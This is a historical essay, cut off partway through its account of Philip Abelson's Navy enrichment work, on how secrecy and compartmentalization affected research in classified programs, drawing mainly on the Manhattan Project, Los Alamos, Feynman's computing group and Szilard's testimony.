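# Effects of Secrecy and Compartmentalization on Research Quality in Classified Programs

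## What secrecy rules do and how they can change research

Classified research is scientific and technical work that a government keeps secret, mostly because it bears on weapons, codes or intelligence. Classification is the formal marking that makes information secret, and anyone who discloses marked information faces legal penalties. In the United States the practice is fairly young. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, a guide written for the Department of Energy's own classification staff, finds almost no limits on the exchange of scientific results before 1940. Early that year a few American physicists began to hold back their papers on nuclear fission, for fear of helping Germany towards a bomb. The war then drew many university scientists into secret projects, and a good number of them went on accepting secrecy afterwards. By 2004 some four million Americans held permission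 to see secrets, according to Galison (2004), in *Removing Knowledge*, who guessed that the classified world was five to ten times the size of the open literature in libraries. (That covers documents of every kind, and experts differ enormously on the count.)

Secrecy rules are meant to keep knowledge from an enemy, but they also shut out critics, specialists in neighbouring fields and, quite often, colleagues in the same laboratory. People have argued since the 1940s over whether research suffered as a result, and by how much, usually with stronger convictions than their evidence supports.

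### The rules

The American rules make a good model because they are public and fairly precise. They are set out in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system, confirms that the order still governed classification in August 2026. An official marks information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to whether its release would probably cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. To read it, a person must have been judged eligible by an agency to see secrets up to a stated level, which amounts to a clearance. They must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, meaning that their own task requires this particular information.

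Suppose a navy is building a submarine. One engineer works on the sonar, the equipment that listens for other ships, and another designs the propeller. Both hold Secret clearances, but under the need-to-know rule neither may read the other's files, because neither task requires them. If managers go further and forbid the two teams to share any information, they have created compartments. If the propeller is remarkable enough, the navy may make it a special access program, with rules stricter than clearance and ordinary need-to-know, and the sonar engineer may not even hear that a new propeller exists. Now suppose the propeller hums at exactly the pitch the sonar listens for. Each team's calculations are correct, but nobody has both figures, so the conflict goes unnoticed until the submarine is at sea.

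Special access programs are meant to be rare. Apart from the President, only a handful of cabinet-level officials and their deputies may create one, and unless a statute requires the program, they must find both that the threat is exceptional and that the normal rules are not enough. Yet the Joint Security Commission, in *Classification Management* (1994), counted over a hundred such programs in the Defense Department, many with their own compartments and subcompartments, and more than 300 further compartments for intelligence. One odd result was that a Secret document inside a compartment could be better protected than a Top Secret document outside one.

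External secrecy keeps information from people outside a program, while internal secrecy keeps it from people who work inside. A program can have a lot of the first and little of the second. Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, was hidden from the world but held a colloquium at which its scientists discussed the whole problem. Arguments about secrecy tend to conflate the two. Quist, for instance, attributes the excellent results of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, under heavy compartmentalization to the fact that most of the world's experts in the field were on the inside. That is a good explanation of why shutting out the world did so little harm, but a much weaker one of why restricting communication among those experts did not do more.

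### How secrecy can damage research

Three aspects of research quality are concrete enough to look for in the historical record: error-catching, idea flow and morale. Error-catching is finding mistakes in data, reasoning or design before they cause harm or waste. Idea flow is the movement of results, methods and questions to people who can use them. Morale includes whether good people will take the job.

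Quist thinks that errors missed by inadequate peer review may be among the most expensive consequences of classification. Any interested expert in the world can read a paper in an open journal, but a classified report reaches only a few cleared readers, possibly none of them specialists in its subject and some of them with a stake in the project. The physicist William Happer, who had seen secret programs as a government adviser and at the Department of Energy, made a similar complaint at a 2010 physics meeting. According to Kleppner's *Secrecy and Physics*, Happer argued that every large project needs feedback, but managers dislike letting others look, and the review committee often comes from the same small community or from the program itself.

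Quist gives the example of the Royal Navy, which chose a system for aiming its ships' guns in 1912 and 1913. Both the competing systems and the choice between them were secret. According to Quist, this secrecy was a major reason the navy picked the worse system and suffered for it at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. The case is suggestive, but a footnote-length account cannot settle how much of the choice was due to secrecy and how much to ordinary bad judgement.

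Secrecy also restricts the flow of ideas, so people can spend money rediscovering results they do not know exist. The Joint Security Commission warned that the government could pay several times over for one technology, because the managers of a hidden program and their counterparts elsewhere might never learn of each other. In the Commission's best example, two military services and the Department of Energy were all working on the same application. One service ran its program as Top Secret special access, with guards authorised to use deadly force; the other used Secret special access; and the Department of Energy treated the work as ordinary Secret. All three managers knew about the others but would not agree on a common standard. The Commission therefore documented friction between the programs, but not the duplicated spending it reasonably feared.

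A less visible effect of secrecy is the loss of informal talk. Studies of open laboratories, which Quist cites, describe a "technological gatekeeper" who keeps up with the outside world and passes on what matters to colleagues over lunch or at the blackboard. The studies found no sign of such a person in classified fields, where information moves mostly through written reports. A scientist with a problem may be unable to discuss it properly with a well-informed colleague in the next group who has the same clearance but no need-to-know. Written reports are a poor substitute for such discussion because they contain answers to questions someone has already thought to ask.

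General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and strongly supported compartmentalization, admitted to a Senate committee in 1946 that secrecy had lowered the quality of some of the scientists' research. He testified that scientists work better the more they know about their own and related fields, but that military security came first. His testimony is stronger evidence than a similar complaint from a scientist because he had good reason to deny the problem.

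Quist infers that secrecy may reduce scientists' motivation, and with it their output. Much of their reward is the respect of their peers, and a researcher at the front of a field has peers in other organisations and countries who will never read a classified report. There is at least testimony that secrecy hinders recruitment. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear program, admitted that it had trouble filling posts because many scientists believed that joining meant giving up publication. However, Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman in the 1950s, maintained that the best weapons scientists would leave if the country stopped testing bombs. Strauss was not neutral, since he was arguing for tests, but his claim only makes sense if interesting work can keep people who will never publish it.

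Quist's catalogue of the ways secrecy can harm research is the fullest of its kind, and Quist, who wrote it from inside the system, was not a natural opponent of secrecy. The catalogue relies mostly on authoritative opinion, largely from committees and eminent scientists, and its key claims are that secrecy "may" or "could" do harm. It lists mechanisms to look for but doesn't estimate how large their effects are.

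### How secrecy can help

The obvious benefit of secrecy is a lead over rivals, and the standard example comes from the race to build the atomic bomb. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. German physicists mismeasured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and gave up on graphite, which would have served them far better than the heavy water they turned to. American scientists had the right value and did not publish it. Quist and Galison both count this as a real gain from secrecy, which seems right. But the German error survived because the people who could have corrected it kept their results secret, and this helped the United States because the error happened to be its rival's.

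Leads of this kind also tend to be short in basic science. In March and April 1939, groups in New York, Paris and the Soviet Union each worked out roughly how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases. If one group had kept its result secret, the others would still have had the answer. Secrecy preserves a lead for longer when it protects things rivals are unlikely to discover soon, such as manufacturing methods.

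The other possible benefits concern the work itself. People may be franker about a weapon's weaknesses when no enemy is listening. The Defense Science Board (1970) accepted that the government should hide serious vulnerabilities until it had repaired them, but warned that hidden faults may go unrecognised. A team working in secret can try an unlikely idea and drop it if it fails, without a newspaper or rival department exploiting the failure. It can also concentrate on the task because it need not stop to write papers or defend its claim to have been first. These benefits are plausible, but protection from embarrassment also shields bad work. The Obama administration's order forbids officials to classify anything to conceal error or prevent embarrassment, presumably because some would be tempted to do so.

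### An illustration with numbers

The following arithmetic helps show how these effects work against each other. Its probabilities are invented for illustration and do not come from any real program.

Sixty researchers who may all talk to one another form 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs. If a program divides them into six sealed groups of ten, each group has 45 pairs, or 270 in all, so about 85% of the pairs can no longer talk. Most of those conversations would have been useless, and a sensible manager will put people who obviously need each other in the same group. The main loss is the useful conversations that no manager could have foreseen.

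Suppose that each independent reviewer has a 0.2 probability of finding a certain flaw. The chance that *n* reviewers all miss it is 0.8 to the power *n*, so three reviewers miss it 51% of the time and twenty miss it about 1% of the time. This is the simplest argument for wide review, and it depends heavily on the reviewers being independent. Reviewers who trained together and share the program's assumptions will overlook the same things, which was Happer's worry. If three in every ten flaws lie within an assumption that all the reviewers share, adding more reviewers who share it will never bring the miss rate below 30%, and adding one outsider could help more than adding ten insiders.

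The same formula applies to leaks. If each person leaks with probability 1%, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% among ten people and 45% among sixty. Dividing the sixty into compartments doesn't change the 45% chance that somebody leaks. It does reduce the chance that any particular secret escapes, since only ten people know it, and it limits what a single leaker can give away. The assumption of independence fails here too, because a foreign intelligence service will target whoever knows the most, and a site with slack habits may leak repeatedly.

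So opening one group's secret to all sixty people raises its risk of exposure from 10% to 45%, but lets fifty more people examine the work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the flaw would do and how valuable the secret is, and a rule designed only to minimise leaks leaves no room to weigh one against the other. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reached the same conclusion in a 2004 study, writing that risk should be "increased to its tolerable maximum (but no higher)" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists [FAS], 2004).

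### Why the evidence is hard to read

To replace those invented numbers with real ones, a historian would need a representative sample of successful and unsuccessful secret programs, which nobody has. Only some failures become public. Galison lists several, including the A-12, a navy attack aircraft on which a special access program spent about $2.7 billion without producing a working machine, and argues that billions have gone to projects that open review would have stopped. He may well be right, but open programs waste billions too, and a list of secret failures can't give a failure rate without a count of the secret projects that went well.

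Other failures stay hidden for decades. In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed with several civilian scientists aboard, and their families sued. The Air Force refused to hand over the accident report on grounds of secrecy, and in 1953 the Supreme Court sided with the Air Force. At the meeting Kleppner describes, Galison said that documents made public around 2000 showed the secrecy claim had no merit.

Successes are probably even harder to see. Most American secrets are due for release after 25 years, but agencies may hold back anything that would impair the country's code systems or the advanced technology in its weapons. Those exceptions very likely cover a design that worked so well it is still in use, but are unlikely to cover one that failed, so the public record tilts towards failure. The queue for release is also long. In August 2026 ISOO counted over 1,200 appeals before the panel with the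 final word on declassification, more than half of them there because an agency had missed its deadline to answer. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the Public Interest Declassification Board was still asking for interview transcripts from the official inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001, which the inquiry had wanted released.

Much of the remaining evidence is memoir and testimony from people with reasons to slant their accounts. Scientists who hated the security officers tend to blame them for every delay, while security officers credit their rules with successes that may have owed more to money or talent.

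No government has run the same program both with and without secrecy rules. Wartime projects combined secrecy with haste, vast budgets and an unusual concentration of able people, any of which could have outweighed the effect of secrecy. The strongest evidence therefore comes from cases where that effect can be traced because somebody at the time had the missing fact or the right objection, a secrecy rule kept it from the people who needed it, and there is reason to think they would have listened.

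## Los Alamos: open discussion inside a closed laboratory

Los Alamos is the usual example of a closed laboratory whose scientists could talk fairly freely inside it. It opened in New Mexico in the spring of 1943 under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who reported to General Groves. It is plausible that scientists do better work when they can talk, but the laboratory's success is limited evidence for this because most of its staff never worked there without open discussion. The exception is a group of soldiers who ran calculating machines for months before anyone told them what the calculations were for.

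### The bargain

Groves wanted need-to-know to apply inside the laboratory too, and he first planned Los Alamos as a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform. Oppenheimer accepted this, but some of the scientists he hoped to recruit objected. Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, both doubted that research would go well in a military setting, according to Atomic Archive's *Oppenheimer and Groves*. Groves partly gave way, and in the *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (1943) he and the government science adviser James Conant promised that the staff would stay civilian at first and become officers no earlier than January 1944, when the more dangerous work was due to start. The army never made them officers. The expected problems with a civilian organisation did not appear, according to Hawkins, Truslow and Smith (1961) in *Manhattan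 District History*, the official account of the laboratory.

Free discussion was a harder issue. Many of the recruits came from other war projects and had already seen compartmentalization hinder work. They also had a practical argument, which Hawkins and colleagues set out. The bomb had to be ready as soon as there was enough nuclear material for it, and physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers would have to solve problems together that nobody could list in advance. It was therefore impossible to say who needed to know what.

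The army and the scientists settled on freedom inside the laboratory and harsher restrictions around it, which was one reason for choosing an isolated mesa. Groves and Conant made Oppenheimer responsible for secrecy among the civilian staff and their families, which also meant that Groves could hold him accountable for breaches. Hawkins and colleagues regard this arrangement as a guarantee that the army would not control what scientists told one another.

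Security restrictions at Los Alamos were severe but unevenly enforced. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes two fences, coloured badges, censorship of private letters from December 1943 and some monitoring of long-distance telephone calls. Until the autumn of 1944, residents could leave the area only in emergencies. But night patrols picked up about thirty documents a week that had not been locked away. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls that workmen cut a hole in the fence to save themselves the walk to the gate, and that he could pull secret papers out through the bottom of a filing cabinet without touching its lock.

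### What the scientists could tell one another

By June 1943 Oppenheimer had settled the rules for sharing information. People could read a secret document if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. Group leaders could grant access to particular pieces of information, and a division leader could give any properly cleared person general access by recommending it in writing. The library kept a list of who could see what. Oppenheimer did not regulate conversation, beyond urging people to think before they spoke.

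Unlike ordinary need-to-know, the Los Alamos rule let people have information that would merely help their work, and the person deciding was usually a scientist who understood the work. Under that rule, the sonar engineer in the earlier submarine example could have walked down the corridor and asked about the propeller.

The best-known part of the arrangement was a weekly colloquium, which began in May 1943 at the suggestion of Hans Bethe, the head of the theoretical division. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Manley's Interview (1965)*, Manley, one of Oppenheimer's principal assistants, guessed that about 400 people came. Someone would report on progress for an hour, and the meeting might continue for another hour. Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart*, a short history of the laboratory's early organisation, says Groves thought the colloquium a major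 security hazard. Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale, and that staff who understood the project would better understand why they had to keep it secret. The second argument is a reasonable answer to the danger of careless talk, but not to the danger of spying.

They compromised by admitting scientists to the colloquium but not technicians. Scientists were those with scientific degrees or equivalent training, whom the laboratory presumed able to contribute. Speakers also tended to leave out details that had more military than scientific value. Staff shared most technical information through group meetings, seminars and written reports, so the colloquium probably did more for the sense of common purpose than for any particular result, which is roughly what Oppenheimer had claimed for it.

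Some subjects stayed closed even to the scientists. Groves forbade them to discuss engineering details at the project's Chicago laboratory and at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that produced enriched uranium, or the production schedules for nuclear material. According to the Department of Energy account, Los Alamos vitally needed this information. In its first summer, the laboratory received estimates so vague and contradictory that its Governing Board, which advised Oppenheimer, said it could not schedule its own work. Oppenheimer did not get permission to visit the Oak Ridge plants until November 1943.

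Secrecy between the sites was also one reason Oppenheimer lost his deputy, Edward Condon, a physicist who had directed research at the electrical company Westinghouse. Condon resigned on 26 April 1943, within six weeks of joining. Groves had objected to a discussion between Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory, according to the Wikipedia biography *Edward Condon*. In a letter quoted by Seidel, Condon told Oppenheimer that compartmentalization meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". He also wrote that he would be more useful to the war effort elsewhere, though he may have said this out of tact.

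Condon left before the colloquium began and before Oppenheimer had settled the June rules, so his experience is poor evidence of how the laboratory worked under them. He complained about being cut off from the rest of the project. Oppenheimer never found a proper replacement, and made do with scientists who had little administrative experience and administrators who had no scientific background. But few people in 1943 knew how to run a large research laboratory, so the post would have been hard to fill even under looser rules.

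### Implosion

The choice of how to set off a bomb illustrates what open discussion could do. Most of the scientists preferred the gun method, which fired one piece of nuclear material into another. The main alternative, implosion, used conventional explosives to squeeze the material and looked much harder. Seth Neddermeyer, a physicist in the ordnance division, argued for implosion at a meeting in late April 1943. He was almost alone in thinking it the better method, but the laboratory let him run small experiments as insurance.

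John von Neumann, a mathematician who advised several military research centres, first visited in September 1943. He was an expert in hydrodynamics, the study of how materials flow, including under explosive shock. After examining Neddermeyer's tests, he argued that implosion might need less nuclear material than the gun. According to *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021), a history of computing at the laboratory, this led its leaders to take implosion more seriously by the start of 1944. That spring Bethe reorganised his theorists and created an implosion group. Edward Teller led it until July, when Rudolf Peierls, one of the British scientists at the laboratory, took over.

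By the summer of 1944, measurements by Emilio Segrè's group in the experimental physics division had shown that a gun-type bomb would not work with plutonium. This was a serious problem because the project expected to have enough uranium for only one bomb by the summer of 1945, but enough plutonium for several. Oppenheimer extensively reorganised the laboratory in August 1944, and implosion later became its dominant program.

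By then the theorists had been working on implosion for months. Von Neumann had proposed a way to calculate an implosion in late 1943. Peierls brought another from his earlier work on blast waves in air, and the two men improved the methods with Tony Skyrme, also from Britain, and Robert Richtmyer. *On the origins of Lagrangian hydrodynamic methods* (Morgan and Archer, 2021) counts all four among the founders of a family of techniques for simulating shocks. The laboratory used calculating machines that Bethe had ordered for the gun to study implosion instead. When the theorist Robert Christy proposed a different design in September 1944, calculations on these machines helped the laboratory's leaders choose it.

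A compartmented laboratory could have managed much of this. Any competent manager would have passed Segrè's result to the people designing the gun, and Oppenheimer could have brought von Neumann into a sealed implosion group. As Manley said, small meetings of senior staff made the decisions in any case. But strict compartments would have put the head start on implosion at risk, because it was a minor project in another division and Bethe's theorists would have had no need to know about it until the gun failed. As it was, they already had calculations under way and a group in place by then.

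Even so, open discussion did not get Neddermeyer's idea a fair hearing. He made his case to colleagues in April 1943, but they did not change their minds until a visitor persuaded them five months later. No internal secrecy rule can explain that delay. Oppenheimer had hired mostly nuclear physicists, who knew little about hydrodynamics, and the people who did were outside the laboratory. External secrecy may therefore have done more harm here than any internal rule, and it would have done even more if Oppenheimer had not been able to invite consultants.

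Feynman told a story about how useful a visitor could be to a research group. Just before Los Alamos opened, his colleagues at Princeton sent him round the groups at the Chicago laboratory to learn about their problems. By his account, he suggested a method to one physicist that solved in half an hour something the group had worked on for three months. He was speaking decades later, and he doesn't say how many groups he visited without helping anyone. At Los Alamos, Bethe liked to try out ideas on him because he would argue back, and the Los Alamos National Laboratory describes him as a critic who found flaws before an idea went too far. Their discussions were a good way to catch errors, but the two men worked in the same division, and most compartments would have allowed them.

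### Feynman's computing group

The calculating machines came from IBM, which had designed them for business accounts. They worked on punched cards, and a simulation meant passing a deck through one machine after another, many times. About twenty people ran them in three shifts. Most of the operators were soldiers from the Special Engineer Detachment, whom the army had picked for their technical skill. The compromise between Groves and Oppenheimer excluded them from the laboratory's open discussion, and nobody told them what the numbers meant.

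Feynman took charge of the work in January 1945. He thought the silence was the main reason it was going slowly, so Oppenheimer got special permission for him to give the operators a lecture on the project. Feynman described the result as a "complete transformation." The soldiers worked at night without supervision and invented better ways of running the calculations. He said the group had done three problems in the nine months before the lecture and did nine in the three months after it.

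The group went from solving three problems in nine months to solving nine in three months, a ninefold increase in its rate. Feynman gave nearly all the credit to the lecture. If he was right, a single act of internal secrecy had been wasting almost 90% of the group's capacity.

The laboratory's historians give different figures. Lewis counts eight problems finished by the end of 1944 and seventeen in 1945. The machines arrived in April 1944, so the early rate was about eight in nine months, or 0.9 a month. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project*, counts twelve problems from April to July 1945, or three a month. Feynman remembered the later rate correctly but made the earlier one far too low. The true increase was a little over threefold, or slightly under if the other five problems of 1945 all came before April. His talk, printed in 1976, three decades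 after the events, is also slightly inconsistent, since in it Christy tells him that the group is finishing nearly two problems a month.

Other changes besides the lecture may have contributed to the threefold increase. In November 1944 the group began to use new multiplying machines, which removed some of the manual steps. In January 1945 Bethe's division moved Stanley Frankel, who had been running the operation, to other work. By Feynman's account, Frankel had become so fascinated by the machines that he had stopped supervising anybody. He also got on badly with the soldiers. The group also had a deadline, because the first test of the bomb was due in July.

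The most important change was probably running several problems at once. At first the group put one problem through the machines at a time, and some machines stood idle while they waited for cards. Later the operators gave each problem its own colour of card and ran two or three together. Archer calls this a major part of the speed-up. Running three problems together could triple the monthly output even if no single problem finished sooner. According to Lewis and the laboratory's website, the time for a problem fell from three months to about three weeks, but this seems to confuse output with duration. When Christy wanted one result in a hurry, Feynman told him that each problem still took much longer than the monthly figures suggested.

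Whether this counts against Feynman depends on why the operators thought of it. Lewis and Archer both credit the soldiers with the idea and place it after the lecture, so better morale may have led to the better method. But a person can notice an idle machine without knowing that the work is for a bomb. The soldiers' method of correcting errors is more suggestive. They realised that a mistake on one card would at first corrupt only its neighbours, so they could recompute about ten cards around the error while the full deck of fifty kept moving. People who saw the numbers as meaningless would have been less likely to notice this, though noticing it required understanding the calculation more than its purpose.

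The date of the lecture also matters, and it is uncertain. Lewis's narrative implies that Feynman gave it in 1944. Archer says it was probably in March 1945, a month in which the group completed nothing. If Archer is right, output jumped only after the new multipliers had been running for about four months and Feynman had been in charge for about two, which would favour the lecture as the cause. However, Archer appears to have chosen March partly because output had stopped, and if so, the date can't also be evidence of the lecture's effect. A month with no results followed by a burst of them is also not very surprising when a group runs several problems at once.

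The laboratory also employed people, mostly women, to work through calculations by hand on desk machines, and Lewis notes that nobody gave them a similar lecture explaining the work. In March 1944 they tested the punched-card procedure by passing index cards from one person to the next, and they reached the speed that the theorists had predicted for the IBM equipment. In a race the following month, they kept up with the IBM machines for two days before tiring. So people could work fast without an official explanation, at least for short periods, although several of these women were married to scientists and may have guessed a good deal.

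The lecture probably helped. Feynman saw the change himself, and his explanation is plausible, since people work harder and notice more when they know what they are working on. The lecture took one conversation with the security officers and perhaps an hour of everyone's time. But the ninefold figure is wrong, and nobody can now separate the lecture's contribution to the threefold increase from those of the coloured cards, the new machines and an attentive manager.

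### Fuchs and Hall

Two scientists at Los Alamos spied for the Soviet Union during the war, and neither knew about the other. Klaus Fuchs, who came with the British group, passed on detailed information about the design of the bomb. Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist on the site, supplied data on implosion and other matters. According to the Department of Energy account, Hall's material confirmed Fuchs's and added important information to it.

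The laboratory's openness made both men more useful to the Soviet Union. The colloquium was meant to show scientists roughly how the whole project stood, and anyone who attended regularly would learn this. The restrictions around the site, imposed in exchange for this openness, stopped neither of them. Feynman, a friend of Fuchs from the dormitory, says that Fuchs used his car to take secrets down to Santa Fe. Feynman once borrowed the car without knowing this.

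Stricter compartments would not have stopped Fuchs from spying, and they might not have kept much from him. Hawkins and colleagues list him with Peierls among the theorists in Britain whose work had reached Oppenheimer's circle by the summer of 1942, before Los Alamos existed. Peierls went on to lead the implosion theorists. With his background, Fuchs would have had a need to know the theory of the bomb under almost any rule, and only a decision to do without him would have shut him out.

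Compartments might have done more to limit what Hall could report. A junior scientist in a small sealed group would have learned less about other people's work, and the less his reports overlapped with Fuchs's, the less useful they would have been for checking Fuchs's. But Hall reported on implosion, which occupied much of the laboratory by the end of 1944. A compartment narrow enough to keep most of that research from him would also have divided the people trying to make implosion work.

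## Separation between the other Manhattan Project sites

Outside Los Alamos, Groves kept people apart much more strictly. Physicists at Chicago designed reactors, laboratories at Columbia University and Berkeley looked for ways to enrich uranium, and factories at Oak Ridge and at Hanford, in Washington State, made the material for the bombs. At its peak the project employed over 160,000 people, most of whom did not know what it was for. Some of the scientists thought this separation was delaying the bomb. One later put the delay at eighteen months, which is hard to defend, but the separation did contribute to the neglect of a useful enrichment method and to a serious danger at Oak Ridge.

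### Groves's case for compartments

Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security", in a passage reproduced in the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. He believed each person should know everything the job required and nothing else. He claimed that besides limiting leaks, this made the project much more efficient, because people had to "stick to their knitting" and could not pursue other interests.

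The Army applied compartmentalization to almost everything. It split staff into small teams, each working on its own part of the job and forbidden to inspect or discuss anyone else's. It divided the factory blueprints so that nobody could learn much from one set, and had firms make equipment in one place and assemble it in another. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014).

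For scientists, the most important rules governed exchanges between Chicago and Los Alamos. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and Chicago's head, Compton, agreed that the two laboratories would exchange only information that would benefit the work at both. They named the people who could take part and excluded information about production reactors, weapons and timetables. On the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person. Taken literally, the agreement barred Chicago from sharing a fact that would greatly help Los Alamos but not Chicago itself. Project leaders could ask Groves for an exception, but they could not ask for information they did not suspect existed. Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, worried that the rules might prove too strict.

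Groves's claim about efficiency seems to conflict with his 1946 admission to the Senate that secrecy had lowered the quality of some scientists' research. The historian Stanley Goldberg offers a way to reconcile the two in *Groves and the Scientists* (1995), which treats compartmentalization as a management tool and stresses that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but as only one of many components. On that view, some loss in the laboratories was acceptable if the whole project moved faster. Goldberg's *Big Science* (1995) reports that Groves found little discipline and not much progress when he toured the laboratories in the autumn of 1942. Within about three months he had committed the project to spending more than half a billion dollars, and he skipped the pilot plants that industry would normally have built first.

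*Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?*, Isenstein's (1995) profile of Goldberg, describes Groves dividing an enormous task into manageable pieces and putting them back together. A large project needs this, but the weak point is that somebody has to notice when one piece bears on another. Isenstein writes that only Groves and his secretary knew the project's full scope. That must be an exaggeration, since the Secretary of War and two colleagues knew enough to brief the leaders of Congress on it in 1944. Still, very few people could connect the pieces, and they were extremely busy.

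Groves was at least sincere in putting speed first. In July 1943 he cleared Oppenheimer because he thought the project could not do without him, even though a security officer suspected Oppenheimer of still having ties to the Communist Party. Groves therefore probably did not keep compartments that he believed were greatly delaying the bomb.

It is uncertain how much security the compartments provided. The project found no German espionage during the war. According to Goldberg, Germany had decided not to attempt a bomb because it expected the war to end too soon, and news of a vast American effort might have changed that decision. This supports keeping the project secret from outsiders more than it supports compartments within it. Soviet agents obtained information from both Berkeley and Chicago, and one Berkeley scientist told them about reactors, which were mainly Chicago's work. Wellerstein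 (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that Groves's security forces caught no spies at Los Alamos. Compartments presumably reduced what each source could report, but nobody has shown by how much.

### Szilard's eighteen months

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Chicago, was the most outspoken critic of compartmentalization. He opposed internal secrecy but had nothing against external secrecy. Szilard (1968), *Reminiscences*, explains that in the 1930s he assigned a patent on the nuclear chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1939 he urged other physicists not to publish their results on fission. He also thought that scientists should lead the project, and Groves disagreed. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, Groves drafted a letter to the Attorney General in October 1942 proposing to intern Szilard for the rest of the war, and only a hasty telegram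 from Compton stopped him from sending it.

The claim about eighteen months comes from Szilard's testimony on 10 December 1945 to the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945). Leviero's New York Times report, *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, gives his reasoning. Natural uranium contains a small proportion of uranium-235, the lighter form that can fuel a bomb. Szilard said that American scientists should have realised by the autumn of 1940 that they could produce enough of it, but the facts they needed to put together were in different compartments. British scientists, who could talk to one another, reached the conclusion and told the United States in the middle of 1941. Szilard guessed that without the delay the bomb would have been ready around the spring of 1944, before the invasion of Europe.

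These dates do not easily add up to eighteen months, since the autumn of 1940 to the middle of 1941 is eight or nine. To reach eighteen, Szilard would have to count some of the time the government took to act after hearing from the British, and compartmentalization was not obviously to blame for that.

The Associated Press reported Szilard's testimony as a complaint about Army officers, but the Army was not running uranium research in 1940, and Groves did not join the project until the autumn of 1942. The compartmentalization of that period came from the National Defense Research Committee, a largely civilian body that took over the work in June 1940 and required its subcommittees to keep information strictly divided.

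Historians have not generally adopted Szilard's figure, and the slow start has other good explanations. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's official account, released in August 1945, says that American-born physicists were so unused to military work that they hardly realised what needed to be done. Goldberg describes divided scientific opinion and sceptical advisers who wanted to spend the money on radar and other projects more likely to help in the war.

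He also describes a review that fits poorly with Szilard's account. In the spring of 1941 Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's war research, asked a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, chaired by Compton, to assess the field. In May the committee saw only a slim chance of a weapon, and in July its recommendation was much the same, although Bush had added engineers. In the autumn he asked the narrower question of whether anyone could build a bomb, and the committee answered that with enough effort it was virtually certain. The members were supposed to look across the compartments, so compartmentalization doesn't explain well why they took so long. In Szilard's favour, the British report that had stalled in Washington was reaching the right people by then, and it may have changed more minds than the new question did.

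Szilard's own papers from 1942 also point to other causes. In an undated draft to Compton, Szilard (1942) complains that he may not talk to old friends such as the physicists Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller about a type of explosion he had himself proposed. This restriction was fairly absurd, but he adds that he had never been definitely cleared for his work, so the reason may have been his clearance rather than need-to-know. He blames the project's slowness on spreading responsibility among too many organisations. In a memorandum of September 1942, he similarly writes that uranium metal production was in a poor state and that the job fell between two divisions of the laboratory. He had approached a promising manufacturer on a hunch, slightly exceeding his authority, and wanted somebody to take charge. He proposed small task forces that would cut across the divisions.

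Another of his examples can support the opposite conclusion. He told the senators that secrecy had prevented the Americans from discussing plutonium production with their Canadian colleagues, who then developed a better process. The Americans would no doubt have liked to have it sooner, but if the two groups had talked freely, the Canadians might have copied the American process instead of finding a better one.

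Compartmentalization may well have delayed the project by some months in 1940 and 1941, when a few more conversations could have brought the right facts together, but the evidence does not support a delay of eighteen months. The physicist James Franck, who also worked at Chicago, made a more careful assessment in September 1945. He conceded that the Army officers had to be unrelenting about secrecy, but described the wasted talent and lost time as a "stiff price" for the country.

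### The Navy's enrichment method

Philip Abelson's work for the Navy allows a better estimate of the harm done by separation, because the delay has a clear beginning and end. Abelson was a young physicist who joined the Naval Research Laboratory in 1941. The Navy was interested in uranium as a fuel for submarines, and he was developing a way to enrich it called liquid thermal diffusion. He put a liquid uranium compound into the narrow gap between two tall pipes, one inside the other, then heated the inner pipe with steam and cooled the outer one with water. Molecules containing uranium-235 tended to gather near the hot surface and drift upwards, so the liquid at the top became slightly enriched.

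The Army's project knew about this work but stayed largely separate from it. President Roosevelt had told Bush in 1942 to leave the Navy out of the bomb project. Groves visited Abelson's laboratory soon after his appointment, and in early 1943 a group of the project's scientific advisers reviewed the method. They considered whether it could produce bomb material by itself and found that it would need more than 20,000 columns and about 600 days of operation before it delivered anything useful. One reviewer, the engineer Eger Murphree, suggested using the method only for the first stage of enrichment, but the others did not pursue the idea. Later that year the Army was reluctant even to supply the Navy with more of the uranium compound.

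Abelson carried on, and the Navy began building a larger plant at its yard in Philadelphia. Oppenheimer heard of the work in early 1944, though accounts differ on how. In one, William Parsons, the naval officer in charge of ordnance at Los Alamos, came across it in Philadelphia. In another, Abelson deliberately passed word through a naval contact. In both accounts, the information came through the Navy rather than the channels Groves had set up for exchange between laboratories.

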